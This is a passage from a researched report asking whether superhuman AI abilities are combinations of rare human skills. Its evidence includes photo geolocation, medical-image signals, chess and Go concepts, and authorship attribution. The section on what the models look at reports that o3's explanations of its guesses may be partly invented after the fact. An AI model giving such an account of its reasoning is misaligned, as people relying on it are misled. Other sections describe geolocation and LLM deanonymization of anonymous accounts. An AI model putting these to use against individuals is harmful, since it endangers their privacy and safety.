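Skills may also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) revised the theory to allow for this. In the revised version, a network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand (the share of examples that need it) to conditional complexity (how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows). For example, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times.

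If rarer skills also need more examples to learn, the number of skills grows more slowly with data. In their formula, the number of skills $n$ grows with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{1/(1+a+d)}$, where $d$ measures how quickly the required number of examples rises. Nobody knows the value of $d$ for language, but as an illustration, with $a = 0.083$ and $d = 0.5$, ten times the data would give 4.3 times as many skills, compared with 8.4 times if $d$ were 0.

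The mix of training data can change how a network learns the same skills. Minniti and colleagues used a task in which composite functions built on basic ones. Networks learned the basic functions first when the composite ones were only slightly more common in the data, but mostly learned the composite ones directly, as shortcuts, when those were five times as common as the basic ones. In another experiment, they trained a small language model to write numbers out in English words, identified 13 candidate quanta from its training history, and built a new model out of them. The new model chose the same next word as the original about 85% of the time, with 36% as many parameters. But number names follow a short, known procedure, and the team has not tested the theory on ordinary text. They also concede that complex skills may develop gradually.

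Some evidence suggests that full-sized language models learn skills in a stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The order in which models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks was similar across all 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. Tasks that combined simpler ones appeared no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. Because the other 22 cases were exceptions, learning the parts first seems to be a tendency more than a rule.

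A skill can also be partly learned. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ten standard computing problems and looked inside them while the loss was barely changing. In binary addition, the network began to represent the digits to carry before its answers improved. Removing that information from a trained network made its answers much worse, so the network was using it. A sudden gain in a test score may therefore follow a long period of learning that did not affect the score.

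### Narrow skills that need broad training

If some skills depend on others, a machine that trains on only one narrow task may never learn it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, demonstrated this with an artificial task: deciding whether 16 particular digits, hidden among 64, contained an odd or an even number of ones. They trained 40 networks on this task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mix of this task and four easier ones, each covering four of the 16 digits. Of these, 27 learned the hard task, usually within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of their examples were of that task.

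The likely reason is that a network can solve the four small problems first and then combine the four answers, which is far easier than finding all 16 digits at once. Networks with two hidden layers learned the hard task much faster than networks with one. This fits the explanation, because the second layer can combine the first layer's results.

Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many real domains. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. A perceptual skill with plenty of labelled examples is probably more like driving. But broad training may be necessary for skills that build on many others, which would help explain why the best systems for mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and cooking. A person who wants to sort chicks, by contrast, can start training at a hatchery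 right away because they have already learned the basics of seeing and following instructions.

Separating the skills after training is also difficult. When Michaud and colleagues tried to cut a trained network down to one skill, they often found that the same parts of the network served several skills. This suggests that a model with thousands of skills does not keep each one in its own part of the network.

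### How an imitator can do better than its sources

A model that learned its skills by imitating many people can do better than every one of them. Researchers call this transcendence. Edwin Zhang and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, when they trained a model on the games of chess players rated 1000 and it reached a rating of about 1500.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways this can happen: denoising, selection and generalization. To study them, they took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that a language model could not already know the answers. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the network and had false beliefs about other parts. They trained the model on the experts' writings and tested how often it completed a fact correctly.

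In denoising, experts make different mistakes, and the mistakes cancel out. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and gave a wrong answer for the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because about 20 of them gave the right answer to a typical question, while the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. The same effect made the pigeons better at spotting cancer when researchers combined their votes.

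Even with the same learned probabilities, the gain depends on how the model chooses its answers. If it picks answers in proportion to those probabilities, it reproduces the mixture of opinions in its data, so it is right about as often as a single expert. If it always picks the most probable answer, it in effect takes a vote among those opinions.

Voting fails when most people share the same misconception. Selection can still work then if people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of different areas, which together covered only 1% or 10% of the facts. They also varied how closely the experts kept to their own areas when writing. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. For a simple case with two experts, they proved that the model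 can beat both only if, on average, the expert who writes more about a question also answers it better.

Selection is probably the most important mode for the accumulation view, since it would let one model combine the knowledge of a lawyer, a chemist and a chicken sexer. But on topics where ignorant people write the most, a model that imitates the usual answer will repeat their errors. The experiment also concerns facts that experts can write down, and much of Trevor Rainbolt's skill is not in that form, because he often can't explain his guesses.

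Generalization goes further, because the model has to answer questions that none of its sources could. In this experiment, each expert knew only one area, and each test question required two facts from different areas, such as a person's employer and the country where that employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples of two facts joined within one expert's area. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Training on more varied wordings of the individual facts raised the score to 37%.

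The model did much better, scoring over 60%, when it could write down the intermediate step before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because each step is one that some expert knows. So a model may have two pieces of knowledge and still fail to use them together, and it helps a lot to let the model work in steps that at least one of its sources could have taken.

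All three modes fit the accumulation view. The models in these experiments do better than any one source, but known skills and facts, together with voting or simple reasoning, explain how. By the third test, none of these results counts as a new kind of ability, although a model that transcended every expert in the world would certainly count as superhuman.

Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources has. The quantization model allows for this, because a quantum is anything that helps with prediction, whether or not any person knows it. Training data also record many things that the people who wrote them could not have predicted, such as how a patient's illness turned out or where a photograph was taken. A model that learns to predict these outcomes learns from the world as well as from people's opinions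 about it, and it may find cues nobody has noticed. RL could also lead to new skills, since it does not depend on imitation. The experiments with simulated experts could not test either possibility, because every correct answer was already known to one of the experts or followed from facts they knew between them.

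## Guessing where a photograph was taken

When a model guesses where a photograph was taken, researchers can measure its errors in kilometres and compare them with those of human champions. Few other perceptual skills allow such a direct comparison.

### What experts look for

GeoGuessr, the browser game that made Trevor Rainbolt famous, appeared in 2013. It gives more points the closer a guess is to the right place. The company doesn't publish its scoring rule, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use a formula that researchers and players have worked out. On the world map, a guess that is $d$ kilometres from the right place scores about

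$$S(d) = 5000\,e^{-d/1492}$$

A guess 100 km off therefore scores about 4,680 points, and one 1,000 km off about 2,560.

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three top players, including the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu, to write down their reasons for guesses across 500 scenes. The players cited infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. For example, short roadside posts (bollards) with a vertical reflector and a black cap point to Austria or the former Yugoslavia. In an example from Georgia Tech (2026), Casapu saw a white house with a red roof and thought of Spain or Portugal. What looked like eucalyptus trees narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal.

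Some cues come from Street View itself, and players learn which car and camera Google used in which countries. Willison (2025) mentions that the stitching software left large rifts in the sky in panoramas of Senegal, Montenegro and Albania. So a player can sometimes identify a country from the sky without knowing anything about its weather. This may explain some of Rainbolt's blue-sky guesses, though nobody seems to have checked.

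Rainbolt said in an interview broadcast by WYSO (2022) that much of his skill is memorising road lines, sign fonts, number plates and plants. He practised for four or five hours a day during the pandemic, and The Spinoff reports that he credits time and dedication rather than genius. MEL Magazine reports that he can play blindfolded while someone describes the picture to him, so at least some of his cues can be put into words. But he has said that he probably couldn't explain why some soil looks Nigerian to him.

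Rainbolt's clips are a poor guide to how often he is right. Alexander points out in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* that in one clip, Rainbolt admits his guess was basically luck and will look like cheating to anyone who sees it out of context. Rainbolt also doesn't claim to be the best player, and has lost to Geostique, whom he considers the best in the world.

### From im2gps to PIGEON

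James Hays began the work of getting computers to locate photographs in 2008, as a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. His program, im2gps, searched a collection of photographs with known locations for those that looked most like the one it had to place. In 2016 Google's PlaNet divided the map into cells and used a neural network trained to choose among them.

Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) combined both ideas in *PIGEON*. They started with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, and trained it further on Street View pictures with automatically generated captions about the region, the climate and the side of the road people drive on. Their system, also called PIGEON, chose among 2,203 geographic cells that mostly followed administrative boundaries. During training, it got partial credit for choosing a cell near the right one. It then compared the picture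 with known places in the five most likely cells and picked the best match. The team used 100,000 locations with four pictures of each.

On 5,000 new locations, PIGEON named the right country 92% of the time, with a median error of 44 km. It also outperformed players in the top 0.01% over 458 matches in which its opponents did not know they were playing a machine. It then won all six of its games against Rainbolt. Earlier programs had also played him, but PIGEON was the first to win, according to one of its creators (Louisville Public Media, 2023).

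Haas and colleagues also looked at which parts of sample pictures influenced PIGEON's answer. Those parts showed vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs, which guides for human players recommend, though nobody had trained PIGEON specifically to use them.

### Alexander's photographs

Unlike PIGEON, which specialized in locating photographs, o3 was a general-purpose chatbot model, and OpenAI had not advertised it for this task. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a picture of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some readers suspected a trick, such as location data hidden in the file.

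In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander tried to rule out tricks. He took the first picture from Street View and the rest from his own unpublished photographs, removed any hidden data and flipped every picture left to right. He also used a very long prompt that Piper had written to improve o3's guesses. The table shows o3's first guess for each picture. Alexander gave the distance for the plain, and the last four distances are straight-line estimates between the places he named.

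| Picture | True location | o3's first guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | West of Muleshoe, Texas | About 180 km |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Above Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | A few km |
| Student's room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio | About 3,400 km |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest | About 3,000 km |
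| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, India | About 1,800 km |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | About 850 km |

Some of the wrong guesses were more reasonable than they look. The model named Ohio only as an example of a typical American campus, and the Mekong was its fourth guess for the photo of brown water. It ranked the Mekong low because upstream dams now trap silt, making the water less brown. When Alexander told it in a new session that the photo was from 2008, it ranked the Mekong first, but picked a stretch near Phnom Penh, far downstream of the actual location.

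The failure on the house photograph is the more puzzling one, since a house has far more detail than an empty plain. But details help only if they differ from place to place, and when Alexander looked up the Minnesota street that o3 had suggested, it looked uncannily like his old neighbourhood.

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the top division, then played five rounds against o3. The model won by 23,179 points to 22,054, according to HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge*. Patterson's guesses were closer in three of the five rounds, according to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, but o3 won the other two by larger margins. Patterson also put false coordinates into the image files, and o3 ignored them. The model searched the web, which probably helped in the Austrian round, according to Patterson's account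 in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Most of his guesses took less than two minutes, while o3 often took more than four.

Alexander doubted that this match showed o3 to be within the human range, because Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt and because about half of his pictures contained signs with place names, which might have let a strong player and a far stronger one score about the same. The objection about the signs is a good one, but the one about the prompt has not held up.

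### The prompt that did not help

Piper had built her prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error, and adding the answer to the prompt. The finished prompt instructed the model to list raw observations, keep considering rival hypotheses and look for evidence against the one it favoured. Many people who tried the prompt were impressed, but they rarely tested the same pictures without it.

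Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* ran that comparison in 2026 on 200 photographs. o3's median error was 83 km with a basic prompt and 102 km with Piper's. The basic prompt got 58 pictures within 25 km and 109 within 100 km, against 59 and 99 for Piper's. Two hundred pictures are too few to show that the long prompt does harm, but a marked improvement would have been visible, so the ability was already in o3 and Piper's method added nothing measurable.

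### Famous places and obscure ones

Other readers of Alexander's post got much more mixed results. One gave o3 a photograph of a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan, with plenty of visible rock and plants, and it guessed Colorado. Another tried unpublished pictures of Siberian streets. The model often recognised Russia only if there was a flag or Russian text, and even then its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

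The most thorough test came from a reader called Disordered Fermion, who used Piper's prompt on ten photographs:

- o3 correctly identified a resort in Costa Rica and a state park in Maryland, came within 1 km in Jerusalem, and picked a factory in Detroit 3 km from the right one.
- It missed by 230 km in Tennessee, 280 km in West Virginia and 760 km in another part of Maryland.
- It placed an amusement park in New Jersey in southern California (3,800 km off), Buffalo in south Wales (5,500 km) and central Illinois in Japan (10,500 km).

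The median error was about 255 km and the mean about 2,100 km, so a test on only a few pictures could make o3 look either very good or very bad. Fermion proposed that it did well on tourist destinations because people take a lot of photographs there. Alexander thought this was the best rule of thumb anyone had offered. Piper's beach and his own Nepalese trail are popular with visitors, while his old street in Michigan is not. He tested the idea on two more mountains. The model recognised Mount Fuji at once, but Mount Olympus in Greece, which he considered less touristy, was only its third guess even after he showed it the full photograph.

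Ten photographs and a few anecdotes can't establish a rule, but larger studies found a similar pattern. PIGEON's median error was below 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of its test locations, and much higher elsewhere. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 1,200 locations in 100 cities and found a severe bias between developed and developing regions. Population density and wealth are not the same as tourism, and dense places also have more signs and buildings to use as clues. Still, we would expect this pattern if a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a cue. A person who had studied millions of holiday photographs would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses.

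### Did OpenAI train o3 for this?

If Daniel Kang is right that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on this very task, the case reveals little about general intelligence.

Alexander found this plausible but pointed to DeepGuessr, a public benchmark on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as models that reason at length before answering. He expected that these two models had received less training after the initial prediction stage, probably too little to include GeoGuessr. Hays, now a professor at Georgia Tech, likewise says that models that read both images and text are "surprisingly good at geolocation right out of the box".

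Later results give Kang's side some support. On Goedecke's photographs, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of 163 km and 157 km, almost twice o3's. The investigative group Bellingcat had already found GPT-5 a considerable step back in a test of 24 models. If skill at locating photographs followed from general ability alone, newer models should have improved at it. Something specific to o3's training may have helped, although training the newer models for other things may have weakened their skill with images.

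The two explanations are compatible. Broad training could give a model most of the skill, and practice on checkable tasks could improve it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed without the company's training records. The proportions matter for the accumulation argument because it requires a model to have thousands of skills. If most of them come from broad training, a developer can give a model skills without knowing they exist, but if each needs its own practice tasks, the model will gain only those for which someone has built a way to check the answers.

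### Champions and models in 2026

By 2026 o3 was no longer the best model at this task, but it was still close. On *GeoGuessBench*, a small benchmark of street-level photographs, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4,771 points, o3 4,671 and Claude Opus 4.6 4,461. The best models are now much more accurate than ordinary people. Mukherjee and colleagues had six volunteers, from beginners to intermediate players, play 380 rounds, and their median error was 996 km. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, had a median error of 5 km on the full set of locations. It named the right city half the time, compared with 7% for the volunteers.

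Experts do much better. In the study by Talreja and colleagues, Casapu named the right country in 97% of his scenes, and the other two players did so in 97% and 90% of theirs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 91%.

The best comparison for coordinates comes from Mao and colleagues, who gave 23 models 42 rounds from the Grand Finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, or 207 km. It did better when it could look around and zoom but not move along the road, scoring 4,646 points (about 110 km).

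That comparison is slightly uneven. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they could place their guess on a map, while the models had to state coordinates from memory. Taking the better of two guesses also raises the humans' scores. Many of the models' worst scores came from failing to answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on a second set of locations, but 4,324 on the ones it answered. Low averages therefore often reflect a model not committing to an answer or running out of steps, more than poor knowledge of the world.

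Anthropic's most capable models may already be better than the champions, at least on some kinds of photograph. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports median errors of 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview and 47 km for Mythos 5 on 6,000 Flickr photographs, without web search or other tools. Anthropic compares these figures with the 151 km median error of top-division players in PIGEON's matches and concludes that models are approaching superhuman ability. Mao and colleagues did not test either model.

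But those players saw Street View scenes in a game that gets harder as the rounds go on, while Flickr photographs tend to show places people have chosen to visit. If models are strongest on much-photographed places, Flickr photographs give them an advantage. Anthropic got similar results on pictures from after the models' training data ended, so the models had not simply memorised the test. A fair comparison would test Casapu and Mythos Preview on the same photographs, and no one has published one. Casapu thinks that perhaps a handful of players can still beat some of the top models, and that soon nobody may be able to.

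### What the models are really looking at

Alexander was reassured because o3 seemed to use cues that people can understand. His evidence was largely o3's own account of its reasoning, and such accounts are unreliable. Talreja and colleagues scored models' explanations by how well they matched the experts'. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 44. A program given the location but not the picture scored 18 by making up plausible reasons, and some small models given the picture scored only 22 to 29.

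Hays suspects that the models recognise a place for many reasons at once and then search for evidence to support the answer, some of it invented. Human experts do something similar when they make a guess they can't explain, as professional chick sexers often do. If Hays is right, o3's explanation about sand and sky is weak evidence of what it used. There is better evidence that PIGEON relies on poles and road markings, because Haas and colleagues measured this directly, but PIGEON is an earlier and more specialised system.

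The first of the three tests is whether any person has the ability. For Street View, some people clearly do, since champions are still slightly ahead of AI in the fairest comparison so far. This is less certain for pictures without roads. Alexander questions whether any human could have located Piper's beach or his own rocks, but he didn't ask a champion to try.

The guides, Patterson's flashcards and Rainbolt's practice all suggest that people can also learn much of the skill once shown. Casapu says that competing against a model and writing down his reasons made him a better player. On the third test, recognising plants, buildings, scripts and road furniture, and remembering a great many photographs, would explain nearly everything the models have done. Their failures on lawns, bedrooms and Siberian streets fit that explanation too.

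This case therefore supports the view that superhuman AI capability is many rare human skills combined. The evidence is stronger because Alexander first took o3's performance as a sign of a new kind of ability, when it was in fact close to what a few dedicated people can do. However, this is only one skill, and the models may also be using cues that no player has noticed. Haas and colleagues suggested that professionals could learn new strategies by studying PIGEON, but they did not report finding any.

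## Signals that no human expert was known to read

At least a few people already knew how to use most of the cues in the photographs whose locations o3 identified. Results on medical images are harder to explain with the accumulation view. Since 2017, researchers have trained networks to extract information from scans that doctors who look at such scans every day were not known to see there.

The first of the three tests is whether any person has the ability, and for an ability of this kind the answer is no. That doesn't refute the accumulation view, which also includes skills that people could learn. Whether that view covers such an ability depends largely on whether anyone can learn it from the machine.

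### Sex and age from a photograph of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients' retinas, the light-sensing layers at the back of the eye. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a British research database, and 999 patients of an American screening service.

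The networks told men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a model correctly ranks a random pair made up of one member from each group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In the British group, the networks' age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

A patient's sex is on the chart, so ophthalmologists have had no reason to guess it from the retina and have never gotten feedback on such guesses. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we should expect them to have no skill at it, even if the cues are easy to see. The "no" on the first test is therefore weak evidence about what people can do.

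It took several studies to identify the cues. Poplin and colleagues mapped the parts of each picture that influenced smaller networks trained on the same data. The maps mostly highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) for sex and the blood vessels for age. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that identified sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. This suggests that the fovea probably matters too. *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology*, a thesis from Tübingen, reports that patches of the optic disc pushed a network towards "male" and patches of the macula, the area around the fovea, pushed it towards "female".

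Maps like these show a doctor where to look but not what to look for. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained their own network and altered retinal photographs until it classified them as more male or more female. The results suggested 14 differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Men had longer retinal vessels with more branches and junctions, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

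The differences are small. Men averaged 349 vessel junctions and women 333, while the typical spread within each sex was more than 50. If these counts follow a bell curve, someone shown one man's retina and one woman's who guessed that the one with more junctions was the man's would be right only about 58% of the time. The cues that Delavari and colleagues verified therefore explain only a small part of what the best networks can do.

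### Recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists had widely believed nobody could do. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one. On X-rays the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

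The researchers then looked for the cue the model was using to identify patients' race and couldn't find it. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, which hides differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.96 for Black patients in one dataset.

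The information also seemed to be nearly everywhere in the image. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks on one square at a time. Each square in the top row gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88, but the bottom centre square gave only 0.60. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

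Later studies suggest that much of the signal comes from how hospitals take the pictures. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the patient's position, contribute a great deal. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built a system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. They also concluded that models separate racial groups by how the images were made, not by anatomy, although the system's top answer matched the known difference in only 47% of their test cases. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks predicted race very accurately from full images of heart scans but poorly from images cropped tightly around the heart.

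Gichoya and colleagues had considered this explanation and doubted it. In two of their datasets, all the patients were scanned in the same places using the same procedures, and networks still did well on images from a single type of machine. But the same hospital may X-ray a bedridden patient differently from one who can stand, and rates of illness differ among racial groups.

If the later studies are right, these networks pick up on how an image was taken, much as GeoGuessr players recognise a country from Google's camera. Radiographers already know how changes in position or exposure affect an image, so the networks' ability would consist of familiar skills plus tallying patterns across many images. But nobody has shown that such settings account for an AUC of 0.97, and whatever the networks are detecting remains the best candidate in medicine for a signal that people cannot see.

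Networks may pick up this kind of information without anyone intending it. When Banerjee and colleagues predicted race from the internal features of a network trained to detect disease, the AUC for Black patients was 0.86. However, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out that a model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it. In the work it reviews, diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so their medical training had probably taught them little or nothing more about race.

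### Disease risk from one night's sleep

Sex and race are already in the patient's records, so doctors learned nothing new from these networks. Predicting illness would be more useful. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (2026), Rahul Thapa, Magnus Ruud Kjaer and colleagues trained a model called SleepFM on about 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from around 65,000 people. These recordings track brain waves, heartbeat, breathing and muscle activity.

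Of the more than 1,000 conditions the team examined, the model predicted 130 with a concordance of at least 0.75, using data from a single night. Concordance is the chance that, given two patients, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who fell ill first. It was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.81 for heart attack.

Some of this has a known explanation. Age predicts dementia and death well by itself, and a sleep recording contains signs of age. The model did better than one given only basic facts such as age, sex and body mass index, so it was using more than those facts. But sleep specialists have known for decades that people who act out their dreams often develop Parkinson's disease later. Nobody seems to have asked specialists to make the same predictions from the same recordings, so we don't know how much better the model is than they are.

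In 2025 Timothy Poterucha, Pierre Elias and colleagues at Columbia University ran that comparison for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Cardiologists normally need an ultrasound scan to find structural problems such as a damaged valve. The researchers tested a network called EchoNext against 13 cardiologists on 3,200 electrocardiograms. The network was right about structural disease 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the cardiologists. The cardiologists evidently saw part of the signal, so the network's ability looks more like a better version of a human skill than a new one.

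All these studies depended on an independent record of the right answer. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points out that many tests use experts' judgements as the standard. If a system correctly detects a cancer that no human can see on the scan, such a test counts the detection as a mistake. To show that the system was right, someone would have to check a year later which patients had become ill. There may therefore be more abilities of this kind than the published cases suggest, mostly in fields where nobody records outcomes.

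### Recognising a writer

Some people can recognise the author of an unsigned text, which places this ability somewhere between Rainbolt's skill and reading the retina. In 1996 the FBI caught the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, after his brother David and David's wife recognised his ideas and phrasing in a published manifesto. The same year a literary scholar, Donald Foster, worked out that the journalist Joe Klein had written the anonymous novel *Primary Colors*. But Foster had also attributed a funeral elegy to Shakespeare, and later admitted he was wrong. In both successes, the text was long, and the reader either knew the writer well or had a list of suspects.

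Statistical methods require less familiarity with the writer. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words to settle most of a long argument about who wrote 12 of the *Federalist* papers. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while James Madison hardly used it at all. A reader could check this by hand, but few would notice the difference unprompted. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried similar methods on 100,000 blogs. Given a few posts, their program picked the right blog more than 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts.

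Language models have made it far more practical to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026) used models to match anonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. When 90% of the proposed matches had to be correct, the models found at best 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

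Those models relied largely on what people had written about, such as their work, their city and their hobbies. A patient detective does the same thing much more slowly, so the answer to the third test ("do known skills together explain it?") is clearly yes. Recognising someone from the style of a paragraph or two would be more impressive. Users have reported that chatbots can name well-known bloggers from short unpublished drafts, but they seldom say how often the chatbots fail. A model may also have been trained on everything those bloggers have published, which would give it something like David Kaczynski's familiarity with his brother's writing, but for a great many writers.

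### Can people learn these skills from a machine?

After finding the five differences between men's and women's retinas, Delavari and colleagues tried to teach people to see them. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. Both groups scored about 52%, no better than chance. Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On a second test, without feedback, both groups scored 66%.

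The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, in which beginners improved sharply once someone told them what to look for. In both cases, much of the difficulty seems to be finding the cue rather than using it.

AUC measures how often a network would choose correctly between two pictures, so we can put the trainees on the same scale as the networks. The trainees reached about 0.66. Delavari's network, trained on only a few thousand pictures, scored between 0.66 and 0.73, so the trainees learned to do the task roughly as well as that network. Poplin's network scored 0.97. The studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but the trainees got about a third of the way from chance to the best network's score.

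Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that Ipek Oruç, who led the work, thinks the remaining gap reflects further differences that nobody has found. Practice might also close some of the gap. Chick sexers needed more than three years to reach their best, and nobody has trained people on retinal images for that long with instant feedback. Until someone does, the answer to the second test ("could a person learn it once shown?") is yes for part of this skill and unknown for the rest.

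Chess provides a test at the highest level of human skill. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the self-taught program's internal patterns correspond to ideas human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the grandmaster experiment, looked for ideas in the program that human players do not use.

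The method first compares the line of play AlphaZero prefers with lines AlphaZero considered and rejected, and finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates them. Each direction is a candidate concept. The method then tests whether examples of the concept help a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, and discards the candidate if they don't. Finally, it keeps only concepts that fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in games between humans.

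The four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. One improved from 0 out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth hardly improved. As a group, they solved a quarter of the puzzles before studying the solutions and nearly half afterward. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three, and worse on two.

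In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed the combination of the two. After training, this player solved two of four new puzzles on the same concept, having solved none before.

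The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. The selection of concepts is a bigger limitation for our question. The second step discarded 97.6% of the candidates because the weaker program did not learn enough from them. Many of those may have been noise, but this step would also have discarded any real ideas that were very hard to teach. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they could learn most of it.

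Much more evidence comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, and players also began to make more moves that nobody had made before. Some of that improvement may come from memorised openings. Professionals still have not caught up with the programs, which also search far more positions than a person can. On the accumulation view, that speed can explain the gap in playing strength, so the gap is not in itself evidence of a new ability.

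### What no skill can extract

The data limit all of these abilities. Poplin and colleagues also used their networks to estimate body mass index from the same retinal photographs from which they could predict a person's sex. The average error was 3.29 points, hardly better than the 3.62 points they would have got by guessing the average for everyone. More training data might help a little, but if the retina carries almost no information about body mass index, no amount of intelligence could estimate it accurately from these photographs.

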